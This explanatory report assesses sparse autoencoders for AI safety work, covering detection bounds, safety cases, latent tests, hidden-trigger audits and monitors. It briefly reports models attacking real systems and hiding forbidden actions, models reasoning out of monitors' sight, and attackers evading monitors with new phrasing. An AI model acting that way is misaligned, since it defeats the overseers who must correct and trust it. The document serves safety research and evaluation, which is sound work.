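With 3 million inputs and a perfect detector, the bound is one in a million. If s is 0.01, it is one in 10,000. If the dictionary has no latent for the danger, s is zero and there is no bound. Even a bound of one in a million may not be good enough, because a model that handles a billion requests a day would produce 1,000 dangerous responses a day at that rate.

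### Known examples and unknown dangers

All of this depends on s, which we can measure only on examples of the danger. People usually write these examples themselves or train a model to misbehave. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still fail on real strategic deception. The team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone lie detection research until there are better examples of naturally arising deception. It is also wary of small models and models with deliberately trained flaws, because they may have quirks that don't carry over to the most advanced systems.

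More tests of the same kind cannot fix this. Suppose a fraction q of real dangers belongs to a kind that never appears in the tests, and the detector misses all of them. The upper bound on the overall miss rate is then

q + (1 − q) · 3/n

If q is 0.1, the bound stays at about 10% even with 3 million clean tests. The tests give no information about q, so someone has to estimate it by judgement. Estimating q is the hardest part of any argument from silence, and the difficulty would remain even if SAEs had no other flaws.

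### Does interpretability have to be complete?

Researchers disagree about how much the failure of enumerative safety matters. In the discussion that followed DeepMind's negative results in 2025, Marks said it was unclear whether exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability would be worth much more than a rough kind. Marks also argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the rough kind should be useful already, and was content to treat SAEs as a clustering tool that loosely connects its clusters to a model's mechanisms.

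Marks also guessed that finding problems nobody anticipated accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. Marks thought most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no labelled data can isolate the part that matters, which is the problem SHIFT addresses. But Marks accepted that people who had wanted SAEs for enumerative safety had good reason to be disappointed.

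Some researchers still want complete understanding. agarriga regards SAEs as the best attempt so far to break down the concepts a language model uses, and thinks finding those concepts is the only way to progress towards fully understanding the model. On this view, SAEs need better engineering, such as an encoder that also uses earlier tokens, or reinforcement learning to choose the latents. agarriga also admits that SAEs did not help with their own research. Cammarata is also optimistic about understanding whole networks, but by studying their neurons directly, without a learned dictionary.

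Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to fully reverse-engineer models but no longer considers that realistic. The forum post *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds* quotes him as seeing no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. The summary of the same July 2025 interview, by Rob Wiblin, gives a more modest target of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. If the concepts are equally common, that would catch 81% of their occurrences, which would greatly help an investigator but fall far short of one miss in a million.

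In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now judges methods by their results on proxy tasks, tasks on today's models chosen to track a longer-term safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and concluded that it would have progressed faster if it had measured success by such tasks instead of by reconstruction and sparsity. It had never known how to interpret a reconstruction error that was smaller but still not zero, or how small the error had to be.

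The announcement gives several reasons to doubt that near-complete understanding is close. The reconstruction error shows no sign of going away. Models may spread concepts across layers, and when a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts can compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models also increasingly rely on long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools. The team still does not rule out that ambitious work will eventually succeed, and it rates SAEs highly for discovering things nobody was looking for. But it notes that SAEs were no better at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests than a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

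Anthropic changed its priorities a year later, in December 2026, mainly because of present needs, according to Lindsey. The company's models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team now focuses on work likely to help within 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model never puts into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

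Marks and the two laboratories have the better case about where to put most of the effort, because finding the cause of one incident is useful even if the rest of the model remains unexplained. But the people who wanted completeness were right that proving a danger is absent requires it. Rough understanding is not enough for such a proof, and the need for one grows as models do more of their reasoning where people cannot see it.

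### What a partial SAE can still add

A search that finds nothing is worth something if it would probably have found the danger. Let p be the probability of a hidden danger before the search, and s the chance that the search would find it if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − s) / (1 − p · s)

If the prior probability p of the danger is 10% and a search has a probability s of 0.5 of detecting it when it is present, finding nothing lowers p to 5.3%. Lowering it to 1% requires an s of about 0.91. In Anthropic's auditing game, even the agents with an NLA won at most 15% of the time without the training data, and a search with that success rate would lower p only from 10% to 8.6%. An SAE did not reliably improve the agents' chances, so finding nothing in an SAE audit of that kind should barely change p.

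An SAE can add more if it catches dangers that other methods miss. For example, if behavioural tests miss 20% of dangers and an SAE catches half of those, together they miss 10%. If the SAE catches only dangers that the behavioural tests already found, it adds nothing, so a team needs to measure how much the methods' findings overlap as well as each method's success rate.

Sparse autoencoders may be most valuable for checking the other evidence. A claim that a model is safe might rest on its good behaviour in tests, which assumes that it behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppressing latents for suspicious content, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, tests that assumption. Latents can also expose flaws in test data, as they did for Smith and colleagues. A single confirmed finding of either kind can overturn a claim of safety, even if the dictionary lacks most of the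 model's concepts.

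## How to argue that an autoencoder is fit for a purpose

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may give an auditor a useful lead even if it cannot show that a danger is absent. Anyone arguing that an SAE is good enough therefore has to specify what it will be used for and explain what happens when it is wrong.

### A procedure

Before relying on an SAE, a team should write down seven things:

1. The decision that the SAE will inform. "Understand the model" is not a decision. "Send requests that score above 0.8 to a reviewer" is one, because somebody acts differently depending on the score.
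2. The guarantees that the decision relies on, out of precision, sensitivity, completeness, behaviour preservation, causal effect and stability.
3. A test for each of those guarantees, with a pass mark set before the test. The test examples should play no part in choosing or naming the latents.
4. The best baseline, which should get the same task, data and effort as the SAE.
5. The cost of each kind of error.
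6. The scope, meaning the versions of the model and the SAE, and the languages, text lengths and users that the tests cover.
7. The events that will trigger a retest, such as a model update, a retrained SAE, a new group of users or a missed case.

Each test has to match the guarantee it is used to support. For example, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate can support a claim that an SAE preserves a model's average predictions, but it doesn't test whether any latent's label is accurate. Noisy benchmarks don't help to choose between two similar SAEs.

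Pass marks are often arbitrary, as Barez and colleagues concede about their own evaluation framework, but you can calculate them from the costs of reviews and missed attacks. Suppose a review costs $1 and a missed attack costs $10,000 on average. A request is then worth reviewing if the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 in 10,000. The threshold should be higher if the system blocks flagged requests automatically, because a false alarm then means refusing a customer instead of using a minute of a reviewer's time.

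Barez and colleagues recommend scoring every interpretability method on five dimensions and reporting all the scores, so that researchers cannot show only the flattering ones. The dimensions are completeness, stability, causal validity, whether the method's importance scores match measured effects, and whether people can understand and use its explanations. This is good advice for comparing methods, but a low score is no reason to reject an SAE for a particular use if the decision doesn't rely on what that score measures.

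### Which uses need which guarantees

In this table, "needed" means the argument for the use fails without the guarantee, and "helpful" means the guarantee saves work or improves results.

| Use | Precision | Sensitivity | Completeness | Behaviour preservation | Causal effect | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses about a dataset | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
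| Suggesting leads in a model audit | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Monitoring for a known concept | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful |
| Steering | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Removing knowledge | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Not needed |
| Explaining an answer | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
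| Showing that a danger is absent | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helpful |

The two discovery uses need none of the guarantees, provided that someone checks each candidate separately.

A monitor needs precision because false alarms can swamp its reviewers, and sensitivity because nobody looks at the requests it fails to flag.

Steering needs only a causal effect, since the job is to change the output and the team can add the error term back.

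Removing hazardous knowledge from a model requires features with a causal effect, for the same reason. It also requires precision to spare other knowledge, sensitivity to catch all the hazardous text, and completeness so that none of the hazardous knowledge remains.

An explanation of an answer needs all four guarantees. It needs precision because it consists largely of the latents' names, completeness to include every decisive step, behaviour preservation to describe the right model, and causal effect to name only latents that influenced the answer.

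To show that a danger is absent, an auditor needs latents for the danger (completeness) that have accurate names (precision) and fire whenever the danger is present (sensitivity). The dangerous behaviour must also depend on those latents (causal effect) rather than on the error term (behaviour preservation).

### Safety cases

Engineers in many industries, from car-making to healthcare, use safety cases to make arguments like these. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a specified application and operating environment. A claim that an SAE is fit for use also needs to specify the application and operating environment.

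A common notation, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses, consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The developer breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each one, and gives an argument for why the evidence is enough. The developer also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and explains how each has been dealt with.

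Suppose the claim is that a monitor catches 95% of requests for malware, and the evidence is a test on labelled requests. The argument is that those requests resemble real ones. One defeater is that attackers may write in a language missing from the test, and the monitor may fail on it, as the "living room" latent failed on French. The developer could add that language to the test or limit the claim to the languages already tested.

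SAE results alone will rarely be enough to support a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists evidence from a model's internal mechanisms as one of seven families of evidence, which also include experimental results, field data and expert judgement. It also warns that traditional safety cases assume stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack.

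Every safety case contains simplifications, and an SAE's account of an activation is one. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call a simplification a felicitous falsehood if it is "true enough" for the decision at hand and helps people see what matters. They want the safety case to justify each one.

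Barrett and colleagues also ask the decision-maker to keep a register of everything they do not understand, and to ask of each entry whether they grasp it and whether their decision depends on grasping it. An auditor who uses an SAE for leads can write "contents of the error term: not understood, decision does not depend on it" and move on. If the decision does depend on the gap, the decision-maker has to resolve it, give good grounds for trusting someone else's understanding, or postpone the decision. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to two scenarios and found that it improved the safety argument, but they have not yet tested how well it measures a person's understanding.

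They warn that a safety case can be coherent only because its writers left out awkward facts, and this applies strongly to SAEs. A list of active latents with readable names makes a coherent story easy to write, so reviewers should ask which active latents the story leaves out and how much of the activation is in the error term.

In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three possible safety cases for models capable of sabotage, and one of them relies mainly on interpretability. Its central claim is that the model cannot commit sabotage or undermine oversight without setting off monitoring of its internal features, which leads to a detailed analysis of the session. The evidence would come from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. If switching off a feature stopped the misbehaviour, the researchers would conclude that the behaviour depended on the feature. As the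 forum post *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* notes, Grosse said that none of the sketches fully succeeds. (ASL-4 is a risk level in Anthropic's safety policy.)

Commenters on the *Three Sketches* post objected that this evidence does not support so strong a claim. Switching off a feature can show that it mattered in the models tested, but another model might commit sabotage through features that nobody had found. The sketch also relied on only three test models, and one commenter guessed that even if monitoring worked on all three, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing completely in real use. That worry is reasonable, because three successes in independent tests leave a 95% upper bound of 63% on the miss rate.

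Another commenter was more hopeful, but only about a kind of feature they thought unlikely to exist. If one feature proved necessary for misbehaviour across a diverse and realistic set of models, and researchers found it with very little tuning on the misbehaviour itself, this commenter would be over 80% confident that it would catch any particular attempt in deployment.

When the evidence can't support a claim of safety, developers can still report what it does support. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) avoids the term "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk rather than arguing that the risk meets a preset standard. It concludes that the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's models as of summer 2025 was very low but not negligible. An internal team and the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the report with access to additional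 evidence, and agreed with its overall assessment but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. A team that proposes an SAE for an important job could ask for the same kind of review.

### Testing a latent for reading or for writing

Researchers often count a concept as found if some latent's decoder direction closely matches the concept's direction. But the encoder determines when the latent fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, audited this practice on a toy network that squeezes 32 known concepts into eight dimensions. The network dropped ten of the concepts. For each of the other 22, Bal took the best-matching latent from an SAE with 128 latents and ran three tests:

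1. Firing: show 500 inputs that contain only the concept, and count how often the latent fires.
2. Removal: set the latent to zero on those inputs, and measure how much the network's output for the concept falls. Divide that by the average change in its outputs for the other concepts.
3. Forcing: switch the latent on when the concept is absent, and calculate the same ratio for the rise in the concept's output.

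A ratio near 1 means that the edit affected the target no more than anything else.

In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired on their concept. Bal calls them candidates for "acting on noise". Only one of the 17 met the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes them all as meeting it. Bal then retrained the SAEs with a fully repeatable procedure and counted only matches that met the standard. This time, 3 of 18 matched latents (17%) never fired on their concept in the poor SAE, and 2 of 22 (9%) never did in a good one. These are better estimates of how often a match that meets the standard fails in this way, though only for this toy network.

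Both failures in the good SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.999. They arose from pairs of concepts that the network had stored in opposite directions along the same line. In one pair, the SAE's latent fired on every input with concept 1. It never fired on concept 8, which points the other way, because an SAE's strengths cannot be negative. Bal's matching ignored the sign, so it assigned both concepts to the latent.

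Removing that latent, which was already off, had no effect on concept 8. But when Bal forced it to a negative value, the output for concept 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. In all five cases of this kind across the two SAEs, the removal ratio was exactly zero and the forcing ratio was between 143 and 310. These latents therefore worked very well for steering towards their concepts, even though they were useless for detecting them.

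These cases are less alarming than they sound. Bal points out that checking the sign of the match would have revealed all five without any edits, and a search for latents that fire on concept 8 might have found a different latent. But the cases show that a latent can pass a test for writing to a model and fail a test for reading from it. Arad and colleagues' latent for "primary" had the opposite problem, since it fired on the right word but steered badly.

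Bal also tried the method on a public GPT-2 SAE with 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so being the nearest match is weak evidence that a latent represents a concept.

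Bal arranges the tests as a ladder:

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching direction | The decoder points the right way | Whether the latent ever fires |
| Firing | The latent fires when the concept is present | Whether it also fires on much else |
| Removal | The latent contributes specifically to the concept when it fires | Whether forcing it works, and whether the result holds on new kinds of text |
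| Forcing, with the right sign | Adding the direction specifically produces the concept | Whether the latent fires by itself |

After the first step of Bal's ladder, the tests a team needs depend on how it will use the autoencoder. A steering team needs the forcing test and can skip the firing test. A monitoring team needs the firing test and then a count of false alarms on realistic traffic, which Bal's ladder doesn't include. For tests that involve removal, Barez and colleagues recommend removing the same number of random components as another control, to check that the damage doesn't come from the edit itself.

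Bal advises using SAE signals only to send cases for closer review, never to trigger an automatic action. That is sensible for untested latents, but the 77% figure is too weak to support a general ban. If a team has measured a monitor's error rates on realistic traffic and finds them acceptable, it makes little difference whether the monitor uses latents or raw activations.

The advice on versions has better support. Bal recommends tying every result to one SAE, one version of the model and one kind of data, and repeating the tests after any retraining. In the audit, the counts changed when Bal retrained the SAEs with the same settings but stricter control over the order of calculations. For the poor SAE, running the same code on Windows instead of Linux changed the count of matches from 18 to 19, because one borderline latent fell on the other side of the threshold.

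### When a lossy code still supports the right decision

Every SAE discards information, but the loss matters only if it leads to a worse decision. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, make this idea exact. They study a controller that reads a few latents and chooses whether a model should ask for clarification, refuse or assist. Each choice has a loss between 0 and 1 in each situation. They compare four average losses:

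- R_full, for the best choices given everything on record about the situation
- R_code, for the best possible rule that sees only the latents
- R_rule, for the best rule of the permitted type, such as a linear one
- R_actual, for the rule that training produced

The code is decision-sufficient if R_code = R_full. Otherwise, the controller's excess loss splits into three parts:

R_actual − R_full = (R_code − R_full) + (R_rule − R_code) + (R_actual − R_rule)

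The three parts of the excess loss measure missing information, the limits of the type of rule, and imperfect training. In one test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 16 latents, the four losses were 0.338, 0.398, 0.444 and 0.466. Missing information therefore accounts for 0.060 of the total excess of 0.128, or about half. A better controller could remove the rest, but recovering the missing information would take more latents, different ones or the raw activation.

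Li and Shen illustrate missing information with two requests that produced the same readings from two latents. Human ratings gave these losses:

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

A controller that could tell the two requests apart would assist with the first and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. A controller that receives only the SAE's latents has to treat them alike, so its best option is to refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125. If refusing had been the best choice for both requests, merging them would not have increased the loss. An SAE can therefore discard most of an activation and still support the right decision, or reconstruct the activation well but lose the distinction the decision depends on.

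A gap also appeared in SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model. Li and Shen tested two separately trained SAEs on 96 situations and, using human ratings, measured gaps of 0.1166 and 0.1082. These gaps remained even when the controller also received the text of the policy it had to apply.

The result applies only to those selected latents, and the controller received only whether each one was on or off. Two on-off readings have four possible combinations, enough for three choices, so the number of latents was not the problem. Li and Shen did not test the SAE's full code, and the distinction could have been lost in the model, the encoder, the choice of latents or the conversion to on-off readings.

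Many of the gaps shrank to zero with more latents, but this is partly automatic, because with enough readings every test situation has its own code and a rule can memorise the best choice for each. A gap of zero on the test cases is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be zero on new ones.

The average gap can also be small when the controller fails badly in rare cases. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests with that code is the one for fabricated documents, and the rest are the harmless request. The best rule on average is then to assist every time, and the gap is only 0.00007, even though the controller helps with every forgery. Li and Shen also define a worst-case version, which tests whether one choice, or one random mix of choices, is acceptable for every situation that shares a code. A safety team should use that version, or set the loss for a harmful response high enough to change the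 average.

Checking situations in pairs can also miss a conflict among three of them. Suppose the acceptable choices are ask or assist in one situation, ask or refuse in another, and refuse or assist in a third. Each pair of situations shares an acceptable choice, but no choice is acceptable in all three. Li and Shen built a case like this by hand, but their best candidate from ordinary language failed when they retested it.

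### One SAE, three proposals

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it into a coding assistant and trains an SAE on one of its middle layers. Three teams want to use the SAE.

The audit team wants the SAE to suggest leads. The team claims that auditors who read the latents find more real problems per hour. It argues that a misleading latent wastes time but does not create a false finding, because the auditors confirm every lead by other means. The evidence would come from a trial on copies of the model with planted flaws, in which some auditors would use the SAE and others would spend the same time with the best alternatives, such as neurons or a search of the training data.

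If the auditors with the SAE found eight flaws and the others found six, the difference could easily be luck, so the trial would need more auditors or more flaws. The argument fails if the SAE adds nothing, as happened in Anthropic's auditing game. It also fails if a manager later cites a search that found no flaws as proof that the model is safe, because the trial tested only whether the SAE helps auditors find flaws.

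The monitoring team wants to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. It claims that for English requests of up to 8,000 tokens, the SAE monitor misses at most 5% of the harmful requests and flags at most 0.1% of the harmless ones. It also claims that the monitor catches more harmful requests than a linear probe with the same false-alarm rate. To support these claims, the team argues that the test requests resemble the ones the assistant will receive.

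Suppose the monitor misses 30 of 1,000 new attack requests and flags 80 of 100,000 harmless ones. If the examples are independent, the 95% upper bounds are about 4% for misses and just under 0.1% for false alarms, so the monitor passes both tests. If a linear probe misses only 10 attacks at the same false-alarm rate, the SAE monitor still works, but there is no longer a good case for using it instead of the probe.

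Attackers could defeat the monitor with new phrasing, and an update to the assistant could shift the monitor's false-alarm rate. The case also assumes that reviewers will recognise the problem when they read a flagged session and will act before the harm occurs. These two claims are easy to leave out, and a commenter on Grosse's sketch raised them about monitoring a model's own behaviour. The company could test both by slipping realistic attacks into the review queue and timing the response.

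The security team wants to show that the downloaded model has no hidden trigger. Someone could have poisoned its training data so that a secret phrase makes it write code with a security hole. The team's argument has five premises:

1. The dictionary has latents that fire whenever a trigger takes effect.
2. The team knows which latents those are.
3. The model can't write the planted hole unless they fire.
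4. The test inputs include every trigger the model might have.
5. None of the latents fired during the tests.

Only the last premise is easy to establish. The first two are hard because, as *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* explains, SAEs generally learn only what occurs in their training data, and the latents that matter most here should almost never fire in normal use. A team could train the SAE on an earlier version of the model, on transcripts of harmful behaviour or on a model that it has pushed into misbehaving, but the latents might not carry over to the real case. The team behind the sketch replied that finding such latents is indeed an open problem, and suggested that combinations of latents might work where single ones do not.

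Removal experiments on models with planted triggers can support the third premise for those models, but they cannot rule out another route in this model. The fourth premise cannot realistically be defended. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases, and ten million ordinary prompts would probably not include the right one.

The team could avoid the fourth premise by watching the latents during real use, as in Grosse's sketch. But it could then claim only that it would notice a trigger taking effect, not that the model has no trigger. It would still need the first three premises, and it would have to stop the bad code before anyone ran it.

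The team can still make a weaker claim. Suppose it plants 20 triggers of various kinds in copies of the model, and colleagues who do not know the triggers find 12 of them with the SAE. If the same search finds nothing in the original model, the team can report that it had roughly a 60% chance of finding a trigger of those kinds, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. That estimate belongs in a risk report, but the company still has to protect itself as though a trigger might exist, for instance by checking the assistant's code for security holes before running it.
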